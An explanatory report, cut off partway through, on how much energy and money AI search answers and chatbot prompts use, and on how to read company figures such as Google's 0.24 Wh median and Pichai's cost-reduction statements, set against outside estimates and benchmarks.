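# The falling energy and cost of AI search queries, and where the savings go

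## What does it take to produce one AI search answer?

AI search answers questions with text from a language model, usually drawing on web pages it has just retrieved. Google offers it in two forms: AI Overviews, a written summary above the ordinary results, and AI Mode, a conversational search page. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini app work similarly when they search the web. Google and other companies report that producing one such answer now takes far less energy and money than it did a year or two ago. A company can pass that saving on to users through lower prices or better service, keep it as profit, or use it to run larger models and produce longer answers. Growth in the number of queries can also use up the saving.

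### The path of a query

A query is one request to the service. Google's crawlers scan the web and compile an index in advance, so a keyword search is mostly a lookup in that index. Google (2009) said a typical search takes under 0.2 seconds, and each server involved works on the query for a few thousandths of a second.

AI search starts from the same index. In its guide for website owners, Google describes two techniques behind AI Overviews and AI Mode. With retrieval-augmented generation, the ordinary ranking systems fetch relevant pages and the language model writes its answer from those pages. With query fan-out, the model also turns the question into several related ones and searches for all of them at once. For example, asking how to fix a lawn full of weeds may trigger further searches for herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. One typed question can therefore require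 several searches and more than one run of a model.

Searching costs much less than generating the answer. *Octen-WebGR* (2026), a study of search over 200 million web pages, measured a standard form of retrieval at 3.9 milliseconds of GPU time per query, which costs about $3 per million queries. (A GPU is one kind of accelerator, a chip for AI computation; Google designs its own kind, the TPU.) At list prices, a million short answers from Claude Haiku 5.5, a small commercial model, cost at least $87, with each answer 170 tokens long. (A token is a word or piece of a word.) This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the list price includes the seller's profit and the GPU figure does not. Google's index is also far larger, and *RAGMark* (2026) notes that retrieval can become the bottleneck when an index is large or has to be stored outside GPU memory.

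Retrieval also takes several orders of magnitude more energy when a language model judges hundreds of candidate pages for each query, according to *Active Learning of Approximate LLM Ranking for Energy-Efficient Retrieval of Long Queries* (2026). In the paper's tests, a small predictor that imitates the large model's judgements reached about 87 per cent of its accuracy using 3.3 per cent of the energy.

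Next, the language model processes the retrieved text together with the question. *The Cost of Context* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2026) describes two phases, prefill and decode. During prefill, the model takes in all the input tokens in parallel, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units fully busy for a short time. During decode, it produces the answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the ones before it, and for each one the chip has to reload the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, from memory. The arithmetic per token is about the same in both phases, roughly two operations per parameter, but output tokens are expensive because of the time the chip spends moving data.

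Ruf and Detyniecki found that an output token took up to about 850 times as much energy as an input token on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, with efficient serving software and one request on the chip at a time. At that rate, a service could read 10,000 tokens of web pages for the energy of writing a dozen. Similarly, *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) reports that lengthening the input from 16 to 2,048 tokens added almost nothing to the total energy when the answer was fixed at 256 tokens.

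Much longer inputs change this, because the model compares every input token with every other and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Cost of Context*, measured a model with 119 billion parameters, of which 6 billion are active for any one token. For one request with *I* input tokens and *O* output tokens, running alone on two GPUs, they fitted this equation for the energy in watt-hours (a watt-hour, or Wh, is what a one-watt device uses in an hour):

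E = 0.077 + (3.47 × 10⁻⁶) I + (9.97 × 10⁻¹¹) I² + (5.67 × 10⁻⁴) O + (8.59 × 10⁻⁹) I × O

For a 500-token answer, the equation gives 0.45 Wh with 10,000 tokens of input, 2.1 Wh with 100,000 and 5.9 Wh with 200,000. Writing the answer accounts for nearly three-quarters of the energy with 10,000 tokens of input, but with 100,000, reading the input accounts for more than three-fifths.

The 850-to-1 ratio and the equation apply to chips that handle one request at a time. A commercial service batches its requests, so each time a chip loads the parameters, it can work on many users' answers. Batching greatly reduces the energy used for writing but saves less on reading, so reading probably takes a larger share of the energy in a working search engine than in these experiments. Google's guide gives no token counts, so it is unclear how the energy for an AI Overview divides between reading and writing.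 A few paragraphs drawn from a handful of short passages would use most of their energy on writing, but a long AI Mode session that covers many pages might not.

Energy also goes to the ordinary processors that feed the accelerator, machines that stand idle in reserve, and cooling. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) also include the supporting models that rank, classify and route prompts in the Gemini app.

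### Energy, cost and price

Energy per query is a physical quantity. Cost per query is what the company spends to produce one answer, including that answer's share of the chips and buildings. Price is what somebody pays for the answer. People use Google Search for free, and advertisers supply the revenue. Developers who build on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models pay $10 per 1,000 web searches, or one cent each, according to *Look It Up* (2025). That is about 3,000 times the GPU cost of retrieval in *Octen-WebGR*. The difference is not all profit, since the cent also has to cover crawling the web, storing the index and many other expenses.

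Electricity makes up little of the cost. Google's figure for the median text prompt to the Gemini app is 0.24 Wh, or 0.00024 kilowatt-hours (kWh). At an assumed 8 cents per kWh,

0.00024 kWh × 8 cents per kWh ≈ 0.0019 cents,

which is about two thousandths of a cent, or $19 for a million prompts. The exact tariff hardly matters. EUCI reports an average of about 9 cents for American industrial customers in February 2026, and that would raise the sum to 0.0022 cents.

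Chips and buildings account for most of the rest. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that a large American AI data centre costs $8.5 million a year for each megawatt of computing equipment. Its model assumes electricity at 8.34 cents per kWh, 71 per cent utilisation and a 14 per cent overhead for cooling and power conversion, which implies an annual electricity bill of about $590,000 per megawatt, or 7 per cent of the total. Electricity has a larger share in Foxconn's estimate for data centres with Nvidia's Vera Rubin hardware. Hardware depreciation there is six times the power bill, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, so electricity is one-seventh of the two combined. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) gives an installed cost of $4.5 million for a single rack of 72 GPUs, two-thirds of it for the rack itself,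 and total running costs of about $0.2 million a year.

If electricity is between 7 and 14 per cent of the cost, a 0.24 Wh prompt costs between 0.01 and 0.03 cents to serve. This figure is rough because the electricity shares are estimates for data centres that use Nvidia hardware, while Google has its own TPUs. The calculation also excludes what Google spent on training the model.

An answer that needs half the chip time saves about half the energy and hardware cost, so the two usually fall together. But a new chip can use less electricity for each computation and still cost more to run for an hour, so a reported fall in energy per query does not establish an equal fall in cost. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* prices a rack of Nvidia's previous generation at about $3 million, while Foxconn's figure for a Vera Rubin rack is $9.1 million.

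### From one query to the total

Three quantities determine how much energy an AI search service uses:

**total energy = number of queries × computation per query × energy per unit of computation**

The second and third terms are averages over all the queries. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) estimates each term. It assumes a model with 100 billion active parameters and an answer of 500 tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, that makes 10¹⁴ operations per query. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second, but Epoch AI assumes that it manages only a tenth of that when serving users, so one query occupies the chip for about a second. The chip, with its share of the server and the building, draws about 1,050 watts on average, so each query uses about 0.3 Wh. ChatGPT's users were then sending a billion messages a day, which brings the total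 to 300 megawatt-hours a day, a steady draw of 12.5 megawatts.

Companies publish energy per query, which is the amount of computation per answer multiplied by the energy per unit of computation. Suppose that engineers cut the energy per unit of computation by a factor of forty while the company moves to a model that does four times as much computation for each answer. The published figure falls tenfold. That fall already accounts for the extra computation, so subtracting it again would count it twice. A tenfold gain in efficiency with no change in the model would produce the same published figure, so readers cannot tell from the fall alone how much of the efficiency gain went into extra computation.

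The published figure does not account for the number of queries. If energy per query falls tenfold, total energy use rises only if the number of queries grows more than tenfold. Economists call this the Jevons paradox when cheaper use itself causes that much growth.

### Why AI search looked expensive in 2023

In February 2023, Microsoft announced a version of its search engine Bing with a built-in chatbot, and Google presented its own AI features the same week. Later that month, John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told Reuters that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search (Japan Times, 2023). The "ten times a search" claim goes back to that interview. Hennessy was talking about money, and he expected the gap to close. *Google Grits Over AI Costs*, VOA's copy of the story, quotes him calling the cost of inference (running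 a trained model to answer requests) "a couple year problem at worst".

The story gives no calculation for the tenfold figure, and the analysts' estimates it cites imply a smaller increase. Morgan Stanley put the cost of Google's 3.3 trillion searches in 2022 at about a fifth of a cent each. Analysts projected $6 billion in extra costs if a chatbot handled half of all queries with 50-word answers. At the 2022 volume, that adds 0.36 cents per AI answer to the fifth of a cent, making an AI search a little under three times as expensive as an ordinary one.

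Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, also estimated that a ChatGPT reply cost 0.36 cents. They put the cost of a Google search at 1.06 cents, much higher than Morgan Stanley's figure, because they spread the operating expenses of Google's whole services business over its searches. A search brought in 1.61 cents, so an extra 0.36 cents of cost would have taken about two-thirds of the profit on it. Across all of Google's searches, they estimated that this would have reduced operating income by $36 billion.

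The energy version of the claim combines Hennessy's ratio with a much older number. In January 2009 Urs Hölzle, then Google's head of operations, responded on the company's blog to reports that a search used half the energy of boiling a kettle. He put the figure at 0.0003 kWh, or 0.3 Wh, including the energy used to build the index. de Vries (2023), in *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*, multiplied this by ten to get about 3 Wh per exchange with a language model. This calculation treats a fourteen-year-old figure as current. It also treats a ratio of costs as a ratio of energy, which is sound only if electricity makes up the same share of the cost in both kinds of search.

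De Vries also reached the same number using SemiAnalysis's estimate that ChatGPT needed 3,617 servers. Running constantly at 6.5 kilowatts each, they would use 564 megawatt-hours a day, or 2.9 Wh for each of 195 million daily requests. De Vries presented this as an upper limit. The agreement between the two calculations made 3 Wh look more certain than it was, because the server estimate assumed 2,000 tokens, about 1,500 words, per reply. Epoch AI later objected that replies in a large collection of chatbot conversations averaged fewer than 300 tokens, and that servers draw about 70 per cent of their rated power in practice.

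De Vries's worst case in the same commentary is that every Google search becomes an exchange with a chatbot. That would take 29.2 terawatt-hours a year (a terawatt-hour is a billion kWh), about as much electricity as Ireland uses and more than the 18.3 terawatt-hours that all of Google used in 2021. De Vries thought this unlikely to happen quickly because Google would have needed more than 500,000 servers, costing about $100 billion, and Nvidia could not have made them fast enough.

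Later figures for energy use per prompt are much lower. Epoch AI estimated about 0.3 Wh in February 2025, and Google measured 0.24 Wh for May 2025. Both figures are for chatbots and don't cover AI Overviews or AI Mode.

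## What reductions have companies reported?

Google reported every reduction in the table below. OpenAI, Mistral and DeepSeek have each published figures for only one point in time. Those figures don't show a reduction, but later ones could be compared with them. Google's cost figures come from its chief executive's quarterly remarks to investors.

| Company | Date | Product | Quantity | Change or level | Period | Left out |
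|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | April 2024 | AI Overviews (then SGE) | Machine cost per response | Down about 80% | About a year, from the first tests | Dollar amount; what "machine cost" covers |
| Google | October 2024 | AI Overviews | Machine cost per query | Down more than 90% | 18 months | The same |
| DeepSeek | March 2025 | V3 and R1 models | Cost of renting the GPUs | $87,072 a day | One day in February 2025 | Number of requests; training; staff |
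| OpenAI | June 2025 | ChatGPT | Energy per average query | 0.34 Wh | Not given | Method, model and measurement boundary |
| Mistral | July 2025 | Le Chat | Life-cycle impact of a 400-token answer | 1.14 g of CO₂ equivalent; 45 ml of water | Not a comparison over time | Energy in Wh |
| Google | August 2025 | Gemini app | Energy per median text prompt | 0.24 Wh, a 33-fold fall | Year to May 2025 | AI Overviews and AI Mode |
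| Google | February 2026 | Gemini models | Serving cost per unit | Down 78% | 2025 | Dollar amount; what a "unit" is |
| Google | April 2026 | AI Overviews and AI Mode | Cost of "core AI responses" | Down more than 30% | Since the move to Gemini 3 | Dollar amount; which responses are "core" |
| Google | July 2026 | AI Mode | Cost per response | Lowest since launch | Since launch | Dollar amount and percentage |
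| Google | November 2026 | Data centres | Computing per unit of energy | Three times as much | Five years to 2025 | Energy per prompt |

### Google's cost statements

Google began testing AI-written summaries with volunteers in May 2023, under the name Search Generative Experience (SGE). It renamed the summaries AI Overviews when it released them to the American public a year later. In April 2024 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, told investors that the machine cost of an SGE response had fallen by about 80 per cent since testing began. In October Pichai (2024) reported a fall of more than 90 per cent over eighteen months, during which Google had also doubled the size of the custom Gemini model behind the summaries.

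Both statements describe the same product from nearly the same starting point, so the 90 per cent reduction includes the earlier 80 per cent. If a response cost 100 units in the first tests, it cost about 20 in April 2024 and less than 10 in October, so the cost roughly halved in six months.

The starting point was an experimental version that only volunteers used. A company has much more reason to cut costs before a general release than at the prototype stage, and by October 2024 AI Overviews was on its way to more than a billion users a month. A steep fall in costs at that stage is unsurprising and a poor guide to how fast they would fall afterwards.

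Pichai did not define "machine cost". The term presumably covers chips, servers and electricity, but not staff or model training. Accounting choices also affect such figures. For example, if a company writes off its chips over six years instead of four, the yearly charge falls by a third even though the machines are the same.

Pichai (2026), in *Q4 earnings call*, reported in February that Google had lowered "Gemini serving unit costs by 78% over 2025", a factor of about 4.5. Gemini models do much more than write search answers. The Gemini app had over 750 million monthly users by then, and outside developers and businesses were processing more than 10 billion tokens a minute through Google's models. Pichai did not specify which of these uses the average includes.

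If the 78 per cent fall was measured per token, the cost of an answer fell by as much only if answers still used the same number of tokens. If the average answer came to need three times as many, including any that the model writes while working the answer out, its cost would be 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 of the old level, a fall of 34 per cent. Pichai also gave better utilisation as one of the causes. Chips that are idle for less of the day spread their purchase price over more requests, so part of the saving may have come from busier machines that do the same work for each request.

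In April 2026, Pichai (2026) said in *Q1 2026 earnings call* that the cost of "core AI responses" in search had fallen by more than 30 per cent since AI Overviews and AI Mode moved to Gemini 3. AI Overviews moved in late January, so for that feature the fall took about three months. AI Mode had moved earlier.

This comparison starts just after the switch to Gemini 3, which may have cost more to run than the previous model. If the switch raised the cost of a response by 43 per cent, a 30 per cent fall would only have returned it to its earlier level (1.43 × 0.7 ≈ 1). Pichai gave no figures for the cost before and after the switch, so the April statement doesn't show whether search answers were cheaper than they had been in 2025.

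In July, Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, told investors that Google had reduced the cost of AI Mode responses in the second quarter to its lowest level since launch. AI Mode launched in 2025 on an earlier model, so any cost increase that came with Gemini 3 had been reversed by the middle of 2026. Pichai gave no figure for the reduction, so the cost could have been 1 per cent or 60 per cent below its previous low. His statement also does not cover AI Overviews.

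Pichai's remarks on search in October 2026 were mostly about volume. Kanchwala, in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*, reports that the number of queries was growing at its fastest rate in five years and that AI Mode queries were about three times as long as traditional ones. Kanchwala gives no new cost per response, and neither does the summary at the head of 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the call. In the translation, Pichai promises more efficient versions of the company's newest models, which would help developers balance speed against cost and let Google serve billions of users.

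### Figures from other companies

In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a blog post, *The Gentle Singularity*, that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh, roughly what an oven uses in a little over a second. The post gives no method and does not name the model, define an average query or list the equipment that the figure covers.

Altman's figure is about a ninth of the 3 Wh that de Vries, an outsider, estimated in 2023. Part of this ninefold difference is a correction to the old estimate, and part is probably a real gain in efficiency. Altman's figure isn't enough to work out the size of each part, because OpenAI has given no figure of its own for 2023.

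Ranking ChatGPT against Gemini is just as hard. Altman gave an average, while Google's 0.24 Wh is a median, the energy used by the middle prompt when all prompts are ordered by energy use. A few very demanding requests can pull an average well above the median. If 99 of every 100 prompts used 0.24 Wh and the other used 10 Wh, the median would be 0.24 Wh and the average about 0.34 Wh, so the two companies' figures could both describe the same service.

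In July 2025, the French AI company Mistral published a life-cycle study it had carried out with the consultancy Carbone 4 and ADEME, the French environment agency. A life-cycle study counts the effects of making the equipment as well as running it. Mistral found that a 400-token answer from its assistant, Le Chat, caused emissions equivalent to 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide and consumed 45 millilitres of water. Those figures exclude the user's phone or computer.

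The study does not report the energy used per answer, and its carbon figure is not enough for a useful estimate. If all 1.14 grams came from electricity, the answer would have used 23 Wh on a grid that emits 50 grams per kWh, and 2.9 Wh on one that emits 400. Both estimates are too high if some of the emissions came from manufacturing the hardware.

The water figures differ even more. Altman's post put water use at 0.000085 gallons per query, about a third of a millilitre, so Mistral's figure is about 140 times as large. A gap that large probably comes more from what each company counted than from how efficiently it runs its models. Water consumed at power stations and chip factories can far exceed what a data centre uses for cooling, and Altman did not say which of these the ChatGPT figure includes.

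DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, published something that Google's remarks lack: a cost in dollars. Its *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* (2025) covers 24 hours at the end of February 2025, when the company used an average of 226.75 servers with eight GPUs each. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per GPU per hour:

226.75 servers × 8 GPUs × 24 hours × $2 = $87,072

In that time the models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. DeepSeek did not publish the number of requests, but if the average answer was 500 tokens long, there were 336 million answers at 0.026 cents each. That is within the 0.01 to 0.03 cents that Google's energy figure implied for a Gemini prompt. But R1 writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, and at 2,000 tokens per answer the cost would be 0.10 cents. DeepSeek also based the total on an assumed rent, not an actual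 bill, and left out training and staff.

At an investor call on data-centre energy in November 2026, Alphabet (2026) did not update Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt. Amanda Peterson Corio, who heads the company's energy and power team, said that in 2025 Google's data centres delivered three times as much computing per unit of energy as five years earlier. She added that they used 83 per cent less energy on cooling and other overhead than the industry average, which is a comparison with other companies' data centres rather than a reduction over time.

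A threefold gain in five years is about 25 per cent a year, far slower than a 33-fold fall in twelve months. The two figures are consistent because Corio's figure covers only the energy needed for a given amount of computing, across data centres that also run services such as YouTube and Gmail. Engineers can cut the computing in each Gemini answer much faster than they can replace a fleet of machines.

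### Why the percentages do not combine

It is tempting to join Google's cost statements into one long fall. A response that keeps 10 per cent of its cost after the first reduction, 22 per cent of that after the next and 70 per cent of that after the last would end at

0.10 × 0.22 × 0.70 = 0.0154

of the original cost, a 65-fold fall since 2023. Nothing Google has published supports that number. The 90 per cent applies to AI Overviews, the 78 per cent to Gemini models in some broader sense, and the 30 per cent to two search features together. The dates do not meet either. No figure covers the last two months of 2024, while AI Mode's move to Gemini 3 came before the end of 2025, so some of its later saving may appear in both of the 2026 percentages.

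Model changes between the periods cause the largest error. Suppose that an AI Overview cost 100 units in 2023 and 10 in October 2024. A larger model then raises the cost to 30 at the start of 2025, and a 78 per cent fall during the year brings it to 6.6. The upgrade to Gemini 3 doubles it to 13.2, and a 30 per cent fall brings it to 9.2. All three of Google's percentages hold in this invented example, yet the response costs almost as much in April 2026 as it did in October 2024.

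Corio's chip figures are easier to combine than Google's cost statements because both chip comparisons include Ironwood, Google's TPU of 2025. Ironwood is nearly 30 times as power-efficient as the first Cloud TPU of 2018, and the 2026 generation delivers up to twice Ironwood's performance per watt. The newest chips are therefore up to about 60 times as efficient as those of 2018, provided that Google measured performance the same way both times.

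Energy figures can't substitute for missing cost figures. Energy per Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, while Gemini's serving cost per unit fell 4.5-fold over 2025. The published figures don't show why these reductions differ. Cost may have fallen more slowly than energy, the largest gains may have come in 2024, before the cost comparison begins, or the "unit" may be something other than a prompt.

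The lack of a dollar amount is a more serious obstacle to finding out where the savings went, because without one nobody outside Google can compare the saving with its profits or its spending on data centres. A 30 per cent fall from 0.03 cents per response saves $90 per million responses, while the same fall from 0.3 cents saves $900. Outside estimates are a weak substitute. Taking 90 per cent off the 0.36 cents that SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 gives 0.036 cents, which is plausible compared with the DeepSeek calculation, but the SemiAnalysis estimate was for a ChatGPT reply, not for Google's first summaries.

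Google also chooses what to announce. Since 2024 it has made four kinds of statement about cost, each using a different measure: machine cost per query, serving cost per unit, the cost of core responses and the rank of the latest quarter. If it published the same measure every quarter, it would also have to show any increases. Pichai's remarks are good evidence that costs fell over the periods he named, since executives face legal consequences for misleading investors, but much weaker evidence about the periods in between.

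### Companies without a figure of their own

When Google published its energy measurement in August 2025, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had not released measurements of the energy their assistants used per prompt. Meta had reported the GPU hours and estimated emissions for training its Llama models, and both Meta and Microsoft had published their total electricity use without separating AI from their data centres' other work.

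The following month, Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft published *Energy Use of AI Inference* (2025), which estimates a median of 0.34 Wh per query for models with more than 200 billion parameters, with half of the estimates between 0.18 and 0.67 Wh. The median matches Altman's number but doesn't confirm it, because his is an average. The paper models typical hardware and workloads and does not report measurements from Copilot, Microsoft's assistant.

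## How is energy per query measured, and how far can the figures be trusted?

Google's figure for the Gemini app is the only company figure for energy per query that comes with a detailed method. Elsworth and colleagues explained in August 2025 how Google metered the machines that answer prompts. Researchers outside the AI companies have no access to those machines, so they either estimate the energy from hardware data or test open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on their own chips.

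### Google's measurement

Google's engineers first listed every language model that serves the Gemini app, including the supporting models that classify and route prompts. They then matched each model to the machines that run it. Each machine consists of a set of accelerators and a host, which contains the ordinary processors and memory that supply them with data. Sensors at the power supply units recorded how much electricity each machine drew. Google also tracked how many hours each machine was assigned to a model and how many of those hours it was idle.

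Four equations turn these readings into energy for each machine:

**total energy = average power × hours on duty × PUE**

**overhead = average power × hours on duty × (PUE − 1)**

**idle energy = idle power × idle hours**

**active energy = total energy − overhead − idle energy**

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the electricity a data centre uses divided by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment. Google's average is 1.09, so cooling, power conversion and other building loads add 9 per cent to the computing equipment's use. Google splits the active energy between accelerators and host according to the power each draws. It then adds up the energy for all the machines and divides by the number of prompts they answered over the same period of at least a day.

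Suppose that one machine draws an average of 10 kilowatts for 24 hours in a building with a PUE of 1.1. The total is 264 kWh, including 24 kWh of overhead. If the machine idled for four of those hours at 5 kilowatts, it used 20 kWh while idle and 220 kWh while active. If the accelerators took 70 per cent of the active energy, they used 154 kWh and the host used 66 kWh. If the machine answered 1.1 million prompts that day, the total comes to an average of 0.24 Wh per prompt.

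These numbers are invented, but their breakdown matches the one Elsworth and colleagues reported for the median prompt in May 2025 (middle column below). The right-hand column covers only prompts that Google handled in the most efficient tenth of its data centres.

| Energy per prompt (Wh) | All data centres | Most efficient tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 | 0.04 |
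| Idle machines | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Building overhead | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Total | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The paper also gives a lower figure of 0.10 Wh, which Google calculated to imitate earlier benchmarks. It counts only the accelerators, and only at the most efficient sites. The narrower measurement boundary accounts for half of the 0.14 Wh gap between the two published figures, and the choice of sites accounts for the other half. In *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, Google's own summary of the work, Vahdat and Dean (2025) call the lower figure "an optimistic scenario at best".

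The full total is about 1.7 times the energy of the accelerators alone, so multiplying by 1.7 gives a rough total for studies that meter only the chips. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) puts accelerators at 50 to 70 per cent of a data centre's energy, which implies a multiplier between 1.4 and 2.

Energy per query also depends on the data center. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers should evaluate AI serving, gives an industry-average PUE of about 1.56. At that PUE, Google's figure would rise from 0.24 to 0.34 Wh with no change to the model or the chips.

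Google's count excludes the user's phone or computer and the outside networks that carry a prompt, because Google does not control them. It also excludes the networks inside Google's data centres, whose energy use the company judged negligible for a text prompt, as well as data storage and model training.

Training is probably the largest omission. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (Yang and Armour, 2026) cites an older Google estimate that inference made up around three-fifths of the energy the company used for machine learning. If that ratio still held, including each prompt's share of training would add two-thirds to the energy of an average prompt. The ratio dates from 2022, before Google had a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, so it may be far off today.

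The measurement covers only text prompts in the Gemini app, and the method would need changes to cover search. It meters machines with accelerators, so when Gemini searches the web, the ordinary servers that hold the search index are probably not counted.

### The median prompt

To find the median for a day, Google calculates each model's average energy per prompt and ranks the models, rather than individual prompts, by that average. It then counts prompts up the ranking until it reaches the halfway point. The day's median is the average for the model that served this middle prompt. Google calculates monthly medians the same way.

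Google's figure is therefore the mean energy per query for the middle model when models are ranked by energy use. A few very long answers from that model will raise the figure, but long answers from a model that uses more energy will not.

Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small number of prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy. These outliers either involve many tokens or go to models that run on poorly used machines, and they change a lot over time. A mean would rise and fall with them and would not describe what a typical user's prompt requires. The median is a good way to describe a typical prompt, but it can be misleading as a measure of progress.

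Consider an invented service with two models. The large one uses 8 Wh per prompt and the small one 0.24 Wh. At first the small model handles 40 per cent of prompts, so the middle prompt belongs to the large model and the median is 8 Wh. A year later the small model handles 60 per cent, and the median is 0.24 Wh. It has fallen 33-fold. The mean has moved much less:

before: 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 0.24 = 4.9 Wh

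after: 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 0.24 = 3.3 Wh

Neither model became more efficient, and the service would use only about a third less energy for the same number of prompts. If the small model's share rose from 49 to 51 per cent, the median would show the same 33-fold fall, while the mean would go from 4.2 to 4.0 Wh. The median can also stay the same when a model does become more efficient. If engineers then halved the energy use of the large model in the first example, the mean would drop from 3.3 to 1.7 Wh and the median would stay at 0.24 Wh.

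The example is consistent with Google's statistic but may not describe what happened at Google. A 33-fold fall to 0.24 Wh implies that the median prompt used about 7.9 Wh in May 2024. That is more than twice the 2.9 Wh that de Vries estimated for an average ChatGPT query in 2023, so Google seems to have started from a high level. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a 23-fold reduction to better models and a 1.4-fold reduction to better use of the machines. They do not show how much of the 23-fold reduction came from improving models and how much came from sending prompts to smaller ones. An outsider could tell these cases apart if the mean energy per prompt were available for both years, but Google published neither figure.

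Outside researchers have tried to estimate how far mean energy use per request lies above the median. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, simulated six kinds of request, from casual chat to long problem-solving, on four model designs based on large open-weight systems. The median request used 0.30 Wh and the mean was 0.80 Wh, 2.7 times as much. The most energy-intensive 10 per cent of requests used 58 per cent of the energy, and the top 1 per cent used 23 per cent.

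One of the six kinds of request is close to AI search, because the model answers from documents it has just retrieved. Those requests averaged 0.86 Wh, against 0.26 Wh for general chat, so Google's chatbot figure may not hold for AI Mode. The result is weak evidence about AI Overviews, because Garland and Heneghan simulated very large models and Google may use much smaller ones to write its summaries.

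The 2.7-fold ratio also depends on the mix of tasks, which the authors assumed rather than observed. Multiplying Google's 0.24 Wh by 2.7 would be a mistake in any case, because Google's figure already averages the long and short prompts on one model.

Garland and Heneghan are mainly concerned about organisations that estimate their AI electricity use by multiplying a typical per-prompt figure by the number of prompts their staff type. This ignores the skewed distribution and leaves out the extra model calls that software agents make on a user's behalf. In the simulation, an Australian university that used this shortcut would miss 70 per cent of its AI electricity at 2026 levels of use, and 93 per cent in a 2030 scenario with many more agents. AI search has a similar problem when one typed question sets off several searches and model runs, unless the company counts them all towards that query.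 Google's method counts the supporting models in Gemini this way.

### Estimates from hardware data

Epoch AI's figure of 0.3 Wh for a ChatGPT query is an estimate, because nobody outside OpenAI knows the size of the model, and answer length and chip speed vary widely. Epoch AI calls the figure "relatively pessimistic" for ordinary queries, but adds that long inputs or reasoning could push the energy well above it.

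Researchers at Microsoft replaced some of the assumptions with published tests of how many tokens a server can produce. Their basic calculation is

**energy per query = server power × PUE × output tokens ÷ tokens per second**

A server with eight H100 chips has a maximum power of 10.2 kilowatts and typically draws about 70 per cent of that, or 7.1 kilowatts. If it produces 2,000 tokens a second across all users, a 300-token answer takes 0.15 seconds of server time. That uses about 0.30 Wh, or 0.33 Wh with a PUE of 1.1. The speed of 2,000 tokens a second is illustrative; the researchers used measured speeds for several open-weight models and repeated the calculation 10,000 times with different answer lengths, power levels and data centres.

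The revised version of *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka et al., 2025) estimates a median of 0.31 Wh per query for models with more than 200 billion parameters, slightly below the 0.34 Wh in the first version. Half of the results lie between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. The estimate rises to 3.91 Wh for answers with a median of 5,000 tokens, which are common when a model reasons at length.

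They also estimated total energy use, for which the median is a poor guide. Multiplying the median of 0.31 Wh by a billion queries gives 0.31 gigawatt-hours a day, but they estimated 0.7 for a billion ordinary queries. Their figure is higher because long answers raise the mean and because it includes an extra 31 per cent for spare machines, uneven demand and networking. About 10 of those 31 percentage points are for network equipment inside the data centre, whose energy use Google treats as negligible. If one query in ten is long, the estimate rises to 1.7 gigawatt-hours a day.

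These studies make it believable that a short answer from a large model uses a few tenths of a watt-hour. Their estimates of 0.30 and 0.31 Wh are close to Google's 0.24 and OpenAI's 0.34. However, Garland and Heneghan took their 70 per cent power draw, range of PUEs and 31 per cent allowance from the Microsoft paper, so their result is not independent of Microsoft's. The studies also model different systems, and none of them had access to Gemini. They cannot confirm Google's figure to two digits, and they do not test the 33-fold fall.

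The newest attempt to cover closed models is Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, whose current version dates from September 2026. The group measured the energy use of open-weight models in more than 2,400 test runs, then estimated a range for each closed model from the open models that performed most like it. The energy figures include the host, idle capacity and cooling, and the emissions estimate also includes hardware manufacturing and building construction.

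The dashboard's defaults are a PUE of 1.45 and electricity from gas turbines that emit 640 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh. With these defaults, the computing for a median Gemini prompt would cause about nine times the electricity emissions that Google reports for that prompt. Users can change both values, and need to before comparing a CLEER result with a company's figure.

Matching models by performance is a weak point of this approach, because models that perform similarly can use very different amounts of energy. Yang and Armour measured 86 open-weight models in October 2026 and found that those scoring above 80 per cent on a mathematics competition differed about 33-fold in energy per correct answer, depending on the model and the hardware. Answer length is not a dependable guide either. Two small models from Google's Gemma family produced almost the same number of tokens in their tests,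 yet one used 23 times as much energy.

### Benchmarks on open-weight models

Two long-running projects measure energy directly, and their results for the same model can differ widely. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, publishes one of them, the AI Energy Score. Its testers run every model on Nvidia H100 chips and record only the energy the GPUs use. They send one request at a time to keep the comparison simple.

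ML.ENERGY, a project at the University of Michigan, tries to reproduce a busy commercial service. Its software sends enough requests to fill the chips and waits until the size of the batch settles. It then measures energy only during this steady period. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) gives the formula:

**energy per request = (energy in the steady period ÷ tokens produced in it) × average tokens per answer**

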